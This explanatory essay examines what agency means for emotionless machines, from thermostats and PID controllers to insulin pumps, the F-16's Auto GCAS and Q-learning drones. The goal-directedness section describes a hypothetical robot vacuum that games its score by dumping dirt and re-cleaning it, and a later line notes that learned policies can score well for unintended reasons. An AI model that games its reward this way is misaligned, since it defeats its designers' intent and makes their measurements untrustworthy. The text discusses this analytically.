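# Machines that sense and respond without emotion, and what they show about agency

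## What does it mean to say that a machine perceives, reacts and acts?

Many machines that were not built to have emotions sense their surroundings and respond to them. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep it near a chosen value. An autonomous racing drone flies through a course of gates at high speed without a human pilot, using onboard sensors and skills it learned in training. A self-driving taxi carries passengers through city traffic without a driver. Computer scientists readily call all three "agents". Philosophers usually keep the word for beings that act for reasons, and many would not apply it to the thermostat, or perhaps to the other two.

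Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, trace the basic idea behind such machines to Ktesibios of Alexandria, who around 250 BCE built a water clock with a regulator that kept the water flowing at a constant rate. Until then, people believed that only living things could change their own behaviour in response to their environment.

### The parts of a robot vacuum cleaner

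A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple, familiar example. Its environment is whatever it can sense or affect, such as the floor, dirt, furniture, stairs and charging dock. A sensor turns some feature of the world into a signal, and an actuator turns a signal into a physical change.

In a technical specification based on its Roomba 600 robot vacuum, iRobot (2015) lists both sensors and actuators. The sensors include a bumper that registers contact, four cliff sensors that detect a drop such as a staircase, a dirt sensor with readings from 0 to 255, and encoders that measure how far each wheel has turned. Some sensors measure the robot itself, such as the one that tracks the battery's charge. The main actuators are the motors that drive the wheels (at up to half a metre per second), the brushes and the vacuum.

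To say that this robot "perceives" the floor means only that its sensor readings depend on the floor. Those readings can be wrong in ways that a person's perception never would be. Each count from a wheel encoder stands for about 0.44 mm of travel, but the encoders cannot detect which way the wheel is turning, so the software uses the direction of the last command. If someone forces the wheels backwards while the robot is under a command to drive forwards, the count still goes up. Mitchell and colleagues make the same reservation about self-driving vehicles, which they say perceive the environment in a way "distinct from human perception".

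The policy is the rule that connects the sensors to the actuators, mapping what the system has sensed to what it does. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig illustrate this with a simplified robot vacuum cleaner in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The robot's world has two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One possible policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

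A policy can also draw on everything that the system has sensed so far. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides adapted from the textbook, writes this as

f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all possible histories of sensor readings, A is the set of available actions, and f is the policy (Russell and Norvig call it the "agent function"). In principle one could write f out as a table, with one row for every history. The two-square world allows four different readings, so a table that covers histories of up to ten steps already has about 1.4 million rows. The program on Roli's slides that produces the same behaviour has three lines, since this particular policy ignores everything except the latest reading. Someone who watched the robot from outside could not tell whether it contained the huge table or the tiny program. Russell and Norvig accordingly keep the two things apart: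 the function describes what a system does, and the program is the machinery that does it.

Computer scientists call a system reactive if it works only from rules of the form "in this condition, do that." *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, describes such a system as keeping no internal picture of its environment and coping only with situations that somebody considered in advance. Early robot vacuums came close to this. According to BBC Science Focus' *The hidden AI tech that’s packed into robot vacuums*, they bumped around at random, changing course whenever they hit something, until they had covered the floor. Many newer models build a map of the home with a camera or with lidar, which measures distance by bouncing light off objects. Such a robot does more than react, because its next move depends on the map as well as on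 the latest sensor reading.

In a feedback loop, a system's output changes what it senses next, which in turn changes its output. When the toy robot sucks up the dirt in square A, its next reading for that square is "clean", so it moves to square B. Most of what is interesting about the machines in this field, including the thermostat, comes from feedback loops.

### The textbook definition of an agent

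Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A system can meet this definition without learning, planning or understanding anything. A thermostat qualifies because the thermometer is its sensor, the switch on the heating is its actuator, and the room is its environment. Roli's slides list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

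The phrase "can be viewed" is important in this definition. Russell and Norvig say that one could view even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They explicitly offer the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. Calling a thermostat an agent in the textbook sense therefore means that one can describe it in terms of inputs, outputs and a rule that connects them, which is true but doesn't show whether it has wants or purposes.

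Some computer scientists have found this too loose. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every computer program is an agent. Under their stricter test, an autonomous agent must be part of an environment, sense it and act on it over a period of time, pursue its own agenda, and act in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that corrects text while a person types might pass. The result also depends on the environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a room without light.

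The thermostat passes this test too, and so does a bacterium. Franklin and Graesser accepted this result as a risk that comes with any definition. It is less surprising given that they count goals designed in by somebody else as part of an agent's "own agenda", so the thermostat's agenda is the temperature the householder has set. This argument will not persuade a reader who thinks an agenda must in some way matter to the system that has it.

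Thirty years later, Lassiter and Bent report that "agent" still has no standard definition in artificial intelligence, and that even leading companies stress different properties when they use the word. They treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. This seems more useful than classifying a system as simply an agent or not, because a system can score well on one dimension and badly on another, as the thermostat does by interacting well with its environment but learning nothing.

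### Three claims that "agency" runs together

In ordinary speech and in much of philosophy, "agency" has a broader meaning than the textbook definition gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out that in the broadest sense agency is "virtually everywhere", since anything that causes a change in something else can be said to act on it. Elsewhere the encyclopedia distinguishes the activity of fire from the actions of ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird. A long tradition going back to Plato and Aristotle separates both from intentional human actions, such as making a phone call. It is not obvious where a thermostat belongs on this scale, and it is even less obvious where a taxi does.

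Saying that a machine has agency may mean that it senses and acts, that it pursues a goal, or that it acts intentionally. People easily move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs different evidence.

Sensing and acting are the easiest things to check for in a system. An engineer can read the specification, or cover a sensor and see whether the output changes. Nobody seriously disputes that thermostats, drones and driverless taxis sense and act.

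It takes more to show that a system pursues a goal. Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised around bringing about some outcome, and a good way to look for it is to interfere with the behaviour. Russell and Norvig give the example of a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle continues and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. The routine normally serves an outcome, but it does not adjust when something prevents that outcome. Some robot vacuums adjust better. Hartwell (2022), in *Sensor breakdown*, describes machines that stop cleaning when the battery runs low, return to the dock to recharge, and then resume where they left off. This is some evidence that their behaviour is organised around getting the floor clean, although a short list of fixed rules could produce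 it.

It also matters which outcome the behaviour is organised around, and we can't settle that just by asking the designer. Suppose a designer scores a robot vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. Russell and Norvig observe that the robot could maximise this score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it back on the floor and cleaning it up again. Such a robot would be strongly goal-directed, but its goal would not be the clean floor that its designer had in mind.

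The claim that a system acts intentionally is the most demanding. An agent acts intentionally when it does something for a reason, because of an outcome it expects the action to bring about. Most philosophers of action hold that this requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause the action in the right way. Evidence of intentional action would therefore have to cover what happens inside the system as well as its behaviour, unless the philosopher Daniel Dennett is right that it is enough for talk of beliefs and desires to predict the behaviour well.

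The second and third claims need not be true together. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on agency describes a theory of "minimal agency", the least that separates an agent from a mere mechanism. On this theory, a bacterium pursues the goal of staying in existence without representing that goal or anything else. Artificial systems lack minimal agency on the same theory, which contradicts Franklin and Graesser's view of the thermostat. Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that philosophers' habit of starting from human intentional action helps make the more elementary forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms. That is a reason to begin with simple machines and then consider more complex ones.

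### Functional emotion, felt emotion, and machines that have neither by design

The word "emotion" also covers two things. When a person walking in the woods sees a snake, fear interrupts what she was doing, makes escape her top priority and holds her attention on the snake. She also feels afraid. A functional emotion is an internal state that interrupts activity, sets priorities or has similar effects, whether or not anything is felt. A felt emotion is the conscious experience of the emotion. People usually have both at once, which is why one word has served for both. With a machine, we can have good evidence about the functional emotion and none about whether the machine feels anything.

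A robot vacuum shows how little the functional notion of emotion might require. When its battery runs low, it interrupts cleaning to return to its dock. One could call this a very primitive functional emotion, or argue that a single threshold is too simple to count as one. The choice matters little as long as nobody concludes that the robot feels anxious about its battery.

When we say that a machine operates without human emotion, we can safely mean that its designers did not give it any and that nobody needs to mention emotion to explain what it does. For example, Hartwell writes that a robot vacuum whose motors are running too hot gets an instruction to "take a break". Although the phrase suggests tiredness, a temperature sensor and a cut-off value completely explain the pause.

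The first point is weaker for a machine that learned its behaviour, like the racing drone. Its designers set up the training but did not write each response by hand, so what they left out is only a partial guide to what the finished system contains. For such a machine, the argument depends more on the second point. Neither point proves that a machine feels nothing at all, because that would require an accepted theory of which physical systems have feelings, and there isn't one.

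Definitions of "agent" in computer science mostly leave out emotion. Franklin and Graesser list nine properties that an agent might have, but only the first four are required, which are roughly that it is responsive, autonomous, goal-oriented and continuously running. Emotional state is part of the ninth, "character", which is optional. Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions do not include emotion. Mitchell and colleagues count the absence of human moods as a possible advantage, since hunger or lack of sleep will not make an AI agent treat one customer worse than the next. They add that agents built on language models are often inconsistent for other reasons.

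### Two hasty inferences

Some things that respond do want something, but a response alone doesn't show this. Inferring a want from a response is one of two quick inferences people tend to make about these machines, and the temptation is strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1944 study by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel as evidence that people interpret even the interactions of animated objects in terms of desires, beliefs and intentions. If viewers do this with a cartoon, the fact that a vacuum cleaner seems to want to get out from under the sofa is weak evidence that it does. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that even for animals, an explanation in terms of desires can sometimes be replaced by an equally good one in terms of drives, which may be much simpler mechanisms.

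The second inference goes in the opposite direction, from "it feels nothing" to "it has no goals". It assumes that only a being with feelings can have goals, and people who draw the inference rarely defend that assumption. The theory that bacteria have the goal of staying in existence conflicts with this assumption, because it attributes goals without appealing to feelings.

Mitchell and colleagues make a similar but more careful argument. They note that philosophers commonly explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that AI systems are not known to have mental states in that sense. They conclude that it is questionable whether such systems have agency at all. This is a reasonable doubt about intentional action, but it doesn't apply to the pursuit of goals. The same paper introduces AI agents as "autonomous goal-directed systems", which is consistent as long as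 we distinguish pursuing goals from acting intentionally.

Suppose a self-driving taxi brakes hard for a cyclist. One passenger says the car wanted to avoid a collision. The other replies that a car has no feelings, so it cannot have been trying to do anything. Neither has asked how the car detected the cyclist, what it predicted the cyclist would do, or whether it would have swerved if the brakes had failed.

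## How does a control system turn a measurement into an action?

A control system measures some quantity, compares it with a target, called the set point, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with one measurement and one switch. More sophisticated controllers also track past errors and predict what will happen next, so they can automate insulin doses or pull a fighter aircraft away from a mountain. Engineers wrote the rules for all these controllers by hand, unlike those for the racing drone.

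### An on-off thermostat

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C on a day when it is 0 °C outside. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls to 19.5 °C and off when it rises to 20.5 °C. Between those two values it leaves the heater as it is. The thermostat, the heater and the room form a feedback loop.

Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree of difference between inside and outside, or about 2,000 W when it is 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outside. A 4,000 W heater then has about 2,000 W left to warm the room. If warming the room and its contents by one degree takes a million joules, the temperature takes about eight minutes to rise from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and about eight minutes to fall back once the heater is off. The temperature keeps rising and falling around 20 °C, without settling there, for as long as the cold weather lasts.

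The gap between the two thresholds protects the heater. With a single threshold at 20 °C, tiny fluctuations could switch the heater on and off many times a minute. The gap also means that the latest reading does not fully determine what the thermostat does. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Even this simple device therefore depends on a small part of its history, which is stored entirely in the position of the switch.

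The householder chooses the target temperature, and the thermostat stores it as a dial position or a number in memory. The thermostat detects only the temperature at its own sensor. If someone opens a window, it responds once the air around the sensor cools, just as it would on a colder night. If someone puts a lamp underneath it, the sensor warms and the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat would keep following its rule even if someone had wired the heater in reverse.

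### Proportional, integral and derivative control

A heater with adjustable power allows much finer control. The standard method is proportional-integral-derivative control, or PID, which engineers use throughout industry. It starts from the error, e, which is the set point minus the measured value. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, give the formula as

u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫₀ᵗ e(τ) dτ + k_d de(t)/dt

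where u is the controller's output, in this case the power of the heater. The first term depends on the present error, the second on the sum of all past errors, and the third on how fast the error is changing. The three constants, called gains, determine how strongly the controller responds to each.

Consider the proportional term alone, with a gain of 400 W per degree of error. The temperature T stops changing when the heater supplies exactly as much heat as the room loses:

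400 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T − 0)

8,000 = 500 × T

T = 16

The room settles at 16 °C, four degrees too cold, because at that temperature the heater supplies 1,600 W and the room loses 1,600 W. No part has failed. A purely proportional controller supplies no heat when the error is zero, but the room needs 2,000 W to stay at 20 °C, so some error has to remain to keep the heater running.

A higher gain reduces the error without eliminating it. With 1,900 W per degree, the room would settle at 19 °C. But the heater would need to supply 38,000 W if the room started at 0 °C, and any delay in the sensor or heater could make the temperature overshoot and oscillate.

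Bernhardsson and Åström explain that engineers noticed this problem early and added a constant, known as "reset", which somebody adjusted by hand. In the example, a constant of 2,000 W solves the problem because it exactly equals the heat loss at 20 °C. But that constant is right for only one outdoor temperature. If it warms to 10 °C outside, the same controller settles at 22 °C, and somebody has to adjust the constant again.

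The integral term makes this adjustment automatically. While the room is at 16 °C, each second adds four degree-seconds to the running total of errors, so the heater's power keeps rising and the room can't stay at that temperature. With an integral gain of 0.05 W per degree-second, the power initially rises by 12 W a minute. After six hours, the room is about a third of a degree below the set point and still getting closer.

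The total stops changing only when the error is zero. At that point the proportional term contributes nothing and the integral term supplies the whole 2,000 W. If the weather warms to 10 °C, the room becomes slightly too hot, the error turns negative, and the total shrinks until the heater supplies 1,000 W. The controller has no outdoor thermometer and no figure for the room's heat loss, but the total still settles at the right value because any other value would produce an error that changed it.

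This stored total can also cause a problem called "integrator windup", which Bernhardsson and Åström include in their list of practical issues. Suppose someone leaves a window open on a freezing night, so the room stays cold even with the heater at full power. The total of past errors grows for hours. When someone shuts the window, the room warms to 20 °C, but the large total keeps the heater at full power and the room overheats. Designers commonly prevent this by freezing the total whenever the heater reaches its limit.

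The derivative term reduces the heater's power if the room is warming quickly, even if the temperature is still below the set point. In effect, it forecasts the temperature by extending the current trend in a straight line. The term is very sensitive to noise. If noise makes the thermometer reading jump by 0.1 °C in one second, the derivative term responds as though the room were warming at 360 °C an hour. Designers therefore filter the signal first or leave the term out.

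### Combining noisy readings with a prediction

Averaging several readings can filter out noise, but the average lags behind when the temperature changes. State estimation handles this better by combining each new reading with a prediction from a model. It estimates the system's "state", which is the set of quantities needed to predict what the system does next.

The best-known version is the Kalman filter. Suppose the last estimate of the room's temperature, together with the heater's output since then, implies that the room should now be at 19.6 °C, with a typical error of 0.2 °C. The thermometer reads 20.1 °C, with a typical error of 0.4 °C. The filter moves from the prediction towards the reading by a fraction that depends on the two uncertainties:

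0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2

The new estimate is 19.6 + 0.2 × (20.1 − 19.6) = 19.7 °C. Its typical error is about 0.18 °C, smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading. The filter then starts its next prediction from this estimate.

The same approach can estimate things that no sensor measures directly, such as the heat in the walls of a room or how much insulin from earlier doses is still active in someone's body. It can also combine sensors that have different weaknesses. An aircraft's inertial sensors measure its motion many times a second, but small errors build up and the calculated position drifts. GPS readings are less smooth but do not drift, so they can correct the inertial ones.

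Any mistakes in the model carry over into an estimate of this kind. When someone opens a window the model does not include, the predicted temperatures are too high, and the filter largely discounts the first cold readings as noise. The more weight a designer gives to the model, the longer the controller takes to respond to something the model leaves out.

### Choosing an action by simulating several futures

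A controller with a model can also use it to compare actions before taking one. In model predictive control, the controller starts from its estimate of the current state, simulates several sequences of actions, and scores each result. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new measurement and repeats the process.

Suppose the room is at 18 °C and the controller plans two ten-minute steps, running the heater at either half power (2,000 W) or full power (4,000 W) in each. It scores each plan by adding up how far the temperature would be from 20 °C at the end of each step, so a lower score is better. It uses the model already described, in which warming the room by one degree takes a million joules and the room loses 100 W per degree.

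| Plan | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, then full | 19.32 °C | 20.56 °C | 1.24 |
| Full, then half | 19.32 °C | 19.36 °C | 1.32 |
| Half, then full | 18.12 °C | 19.43 °C | 2.45 |
| Half, then half | 18.12 °C | 18.23 °C | 3.65 |

The controller turns the heater to full power. Suppose the sun then comes out, and ten minutes later the room is at 19.8 °C instead of the predicted 19.32 °C. The original plan called for full power again, but a new simulation shows that this would take the room to about 21 °C. Half power would keep it close to 19.8 °C, so the controller switches to that. It cannot detect the sun, but it can correct for the sun's effect because it replans at every step.

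Real controllers usually simulate many more steps ahead and use mathematical optimisation to find the best plan, because the number of possible plans grows too quickly to check each one. They can also enforce limits, such as by rejecting any plan that would take the room above 21 °C. The target is part of the scoring rule, and changing the rule changes the behaviour. If the designer added a penalty for using electricity, the controller could choose "full, then half" from the same simulations.

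A model used in this way is a simple world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the results of its actions. A thermostat has no such model, so nothing in it represents the room at 20.5 °C before the room reaches that temperature. Model predictive control selects an action because of the outcome it predicts, which at least resembles acting for a reason. But the resemblance is easy to overstate, because the predicted outcome is a number in a table and the preference for it is a scoring rule that somebody else wrote.

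### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages organs over the years, while too much makes it fall, which can quickly cause confusion or unconsciousness. An automated delivery system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm. The sensor sits just under the skin and typically takes a reading every five minutes. It measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level lags a few minutes behind the level in the blood.

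Controlling blood sugar with an insulin pump is harder than heating a room because insulin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it. A controller that gave insulin only in proportion to the current error would keep adding doses before the earlier ones had taken effect. The algorithm therefore needs some form of prediction.

*Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* reports a trial of an automated insulin system that used model predictive control. This type of algorithm simulates how possible doses would affect future glucose, delivers the first dose of the best plan and recalculates after later readings. To emphasise safety, the researchers chose a less aggressive version of their earlier algorithm. Thirty-six adults each spent 12 days with the automated system and 12 days with an ordinary pump and sensor, living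 at home without remote monitoring. Their glucose was between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL) for 61% of the time with the ordinary equipment and 69% with the automated system. Time below that range fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. The automated system was running for only 90.2% of the time, so people still had to be able to manage without it.

Tandem's Control-IQ system forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and compares the forecast with fixed thresholds. In its standard mode, it reduces the background supply of insulin if the forecast is below 112.5 mg/dL, stops it below 70 and increases it above 160. If the forecast is above 180, it can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour.

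The main randomised trial of Control-IQ assigned 168 people aged 14 or over to this system or to a sensor and pump without it, and followed them for six months. *New closed-loop insulin systems*, a review, reports that time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, about 2.4 extra hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Time with low glucose also fell relative to the control group, and every participant completed the trial. Because the control group had sensors and pumps too, the difference is good evidence that closing the loop itself helped.

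Later work has found gains of about the same size. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds a gain of 11.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.54 to 13.97), but no significant reduction in low glucose during the day. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* analyses nearly a billion data points from more than 9,000 users. Time in range rose by over ten percentage points within two weeks and stayed there for the year, and the median user had the automation running 94% of the time. This analysis shows that the benefit lasts outside a trial. The randomised trials are better evidence of cause, because the analysis had no control group and left out people without enough sensor data.

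Young children's glucose is hard to control because they eat and move unpredictably. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* cites a 13-week trial in 102 children aged two to six, in which time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. Two episodes of severe low glucose occurred in the Control-IQ group and one in the standard-care group, which was half the size, so the rates were identical. Three episodes are too few to support any conclusion about safety.

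Several people help choose the target. Clinicians use the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL to judge results. Tandem's engineers chose the thresholds that trigger changes in dose, and the pump's software stores them. The wearer can switch to other thresholds for sleep or exercise. The wearer and a clinician also enter personal settings, such as how far one unit of insulin lowers the wearer's glucose.

Control-IQ is called a "hybrid" system because its controller cannot detect a meal, so the wearer still has to announce meals and request insulin for them. If the wearer forgets, the algorithm can't respond to the food until glucose starts to rise, and by then the insulin will be late. The controller also has no direct measurement of illness or stress. If the tube that carries the insulin has come loose from the skin, the pump may record a dose that never reached the body, and the algorithm will then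 count that insulin as active. All these events reach the controller as glucose readings that differ from the forecast, and the readings alone are often not enough to identify the cause.

Some evidence suggests that meals are an important part of the difficulty. In a study of toddlers and preschoolers, *Safety and Performance of the Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ*, time with high glucose fell from 34.1% to 25.7% over the whole day, but from 38.9% to 22.4% overnight, when children rarely eat. However, the pooled trials found similar gains in time in range by day and by night, so this evidence is tentative.

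### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Unlike an insulin controller, which makes small corrections all day, an automatic ground collision avoidance system does nothing noticeable on almost every flight. On rare occasions, it takes control of the aircraft for a few seconds. It is meant to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, counts 23 pilots and 29 aircraft that the American military lost in such crashes between 2000 and 2013, among the fighter types that could have carried the system. Earlier devices warned the pilot to pull up, so they could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

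The F-16's version, Auto GCAS, repeats the same calculation 12 times a second. It uses the aircraft's position and motion, measured by GPS and inertial sensors, to predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery manoeuvre now, rolling until its wings are level and pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It then scans a stored terrain map in a fan shape ahead of the aircraft, divides the fan into bands by distance, and keeps only the highest point in each band. This reduces the three-dimensional terrain to a profile of height against distance, which the computer can check quickly. If the predicted path touches the profile plus a safety margin, the autopilot flies the manoeuvre.

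The system predicts the aircraft's escape path as well as where it is heading, because a fighter diving towards a mountain may be safe if it still has plenty of room to pull up. The escape manoeuvre depends on how far the aircraft has banked. If it has banked by 90 degrees or less, the autopilot rolls and pulls up at the same time. If it has banked further, the autopilot first rolls it back to less than 90 degrees, because pulling up while upside down would take it towards the ground.

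In terms of model predictive control, Auto GCAS simulates only one plan, and the only choice is when to start it. That works for a fighter, which can climb over most things. Suplisson describes a NASA test on a small drone that compared three escapes: straight ahead, a left turn and a right turn. Of the 52 valid recoveries, 24 went left, 26 went right and two went straight. The system never interrupted a flight unnecessarily when all three options were available, but it did so repeatedly when the team switched off the turns, because an aircraft that can only go over a hill has to start climbing well before it would need to turn.

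The designers care a great deal about avoiding unnecessary interruptions. Suplisson lists avoiding the ground third among the priorities of a ground collision system, after "Do No Harm" and "Do Not Interfere". "Do No Harm" means that the system should act only when it is very likely to improve the situation. If the navigation data degrade too far, for instance, Auto GCAS goes into standby. "Do Not Interfere" means that the system should not take control while an alert pilot would still be comfortable flying the aircraft. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, explains that pilots will turn off a system that keeps interfering and so lose its protection.

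This is why the system waits until the last moment. In 1997, engineers ran flight tests to find out how long it should wait. Test pilots triggered the same recovery manoeuvre at lower and lower altitudes and rated their anxiety each time. The engineers measured "time available", which reaches zero when the manoeuvre can no longer save the aircraft. Judging by the pilots' ratings, the boundary between a nuisance and a welcome rescue was 1.5 seconds, so the F-16 system takes over only when less time than that is available. Although human anxiety determined the threshold, the finished system only has to compare numbers and needs nothing that works like anxiety.

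Early versions of the system detected canyon walls and interrupted pilots who were deliberately flying low between them. The engineers changed the system to narrow its scan when it detects deliberate low flying. Suplisson notes that this reduces both false alarms and protection.

The record in service is impressive, though most of the figures come from organisations that built or use the system. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) gives an Air Force total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s by April 2022. Each "save" involves a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but the F-16 total can be roughly checked against a loss rate. Suplisson's figures include 17 F-16s lost in 14 years, or about 1.2 a year. That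 rate would mean about nine losses between late 2014 and April 2022, which is reasonably close to the 12 saves. The FAA VAIL Project also states that F-16s with the system had no crashes of this type in more than eight years. Changes in fleet size and in how the fleet flew could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The Air Force Research Laboratory helped to develop the system, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. Suplisson explains that the figure comes from engineers who sorted past F-16 crashes into nine categories, flew 48 test flights across them, and concluded that the system would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98% of the accidents. This is a good test against known accidents, but future ones may differ.

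On the F-16, engineers chose the safety margin, and pilots' ratings determined the 1.5 seconds. The aircraft's software stores both, along with the terrain map. In the first version for the F-22, which the Air Force was testing when Suplisson wrote, the pilot instead selected a minimum altitude, much as a householder sets a thermostat. The autopilot pulled up if it predicted that the aircraft would go below that altitude.

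Auto GCAS on the F-16 relies entirely on a stored map to locate the ground, rather than sensing it in flight. The designers avoided radar because its signals could reveal the aircraft to an enemy. The map's data come mainly from a space shuttle mission in February 2000, and its points are about 90 metres apart. The shuttle's radar picked up some buildings and treetops as well as bare ground, but the calculation leaves out a tower built later unless somebody has updated the map.

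The system does not monitor the pilot either. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness during a manoeuvre over the American Southwest. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover", saw the ground approaching fast and started to pull up, but Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery. It would have done the same if he had been awake and looking the wrong way.

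Suplisson recounts a 1995 test flight in which an undetected fault caused an automated bombing system to roll an F-16 towards the ground from 500 feet. An early version of Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet and levelled the aircraft out at 290 feet. The pilot reacted half a second later than the system did, and according to the post-flight analysis, that delay would have put the bottom of his recovery 185 feet underground.

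## What changes when a machine learns its behaviour?

Engineers wrote every rule in Auto GCAS. Good rules are much harder to write by hand for a racing drone, which flies close to its physical limits and has to correct its motors hundreds of times a second. Engineers instead decide how to score the drone's flying, and a training program adjusts the policy until it scores well. The engineers therefore choose the behaviour only indirectly, and a policy can score well in training for reasons they did not intend.

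### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. At each step the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces an action. It then receives a reward, which is just a number, and a new state that depends partly on what it did. The aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over a whole episode, such as one race.

The difficulty is that a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. A drone that swings wide before a gate gains nothing at that moment, even if the wide turn is what gets it through the gate. One solution is a method called Q-learning, which Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains in the course of arguing that reinforcement learners are agents. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each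 action it calculates the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the learner has just received, s' is the new state, and a' is the best action there according to the learner's current estimates. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a new estimate of the action's value, made one step later. If the new estimate is higher than the old one, the error is positive and the learner raises Q(s, a).

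Suppose a drone starts at A. It can swing wide to reach B, line up to reach C, and then fly through a gate for a reward of 10. From A it can instead fly to a nearby marker for a reward of 2. Either reward ends the run. All the estimates start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update corrects half of the error.

On the first run through the gate, the first two actions bring no reward and lead to states whose estimated values are still zero, so their errors are zero. The last action has an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, lining up at B still brings no reward, but it now leads to a state with an estimated value of 5, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. On the third run, the credit reaches A, where swinging wide has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 2.25 − 0, or about 2.03.

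| Estimates after | Swing wide at A | Line up at B | Fly through the gate at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Run 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Run 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many runs | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

After the fourth run, the drone's estimate for swinging wide is higher than the 2 points for the marker, so it swings wide from then on. Nobody told it to do this, and it never received a reward for doing so. It had to try the wide turn several times while the marker still had the higher estimate, which is why these learners take some actions at random early in training.

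The finished table of estimates holds a high number for swinging wide at A but nothing about the gate, because it does not predict where actions lead. Model predictive control simulates the outcome before acting, so in this respect it is closer than Q-learning to acting for an expected outcome. Some other reinforcement learners do build a world model. One that Butlin describes, R-Max, records the state and reward that followed each action and uses these records to look several steps ahead before it acts.

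### Learning from correct answers

In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct output. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a program from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it received an image, assigned a probability to each category, and then received the correct label. An algorithm adjusted the network to give that label a higher probability next time.

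AlexNet's output doesn't affect which image comes next, and its training only compares each output with the correct one. It therefore can't learn anything like the wide turn, where an action that brings no immediate reward puts the learner in a better position later.

Engineers can also train a robot this way by recording what an expert does in each situation and having a network learn to copy it. The robot may behave much like the expert as long as events resemble the recordings. But a small mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered. The recordings contain no correct response for that situation, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. Once the robot is working, its outputs affect its later inputs, but its training didn't account for this.

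### How Swift learned to race

Human drone racers steer a drone through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h, while wearing a headset that shows video from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat human champions at this sport using only its own sensors and computer.

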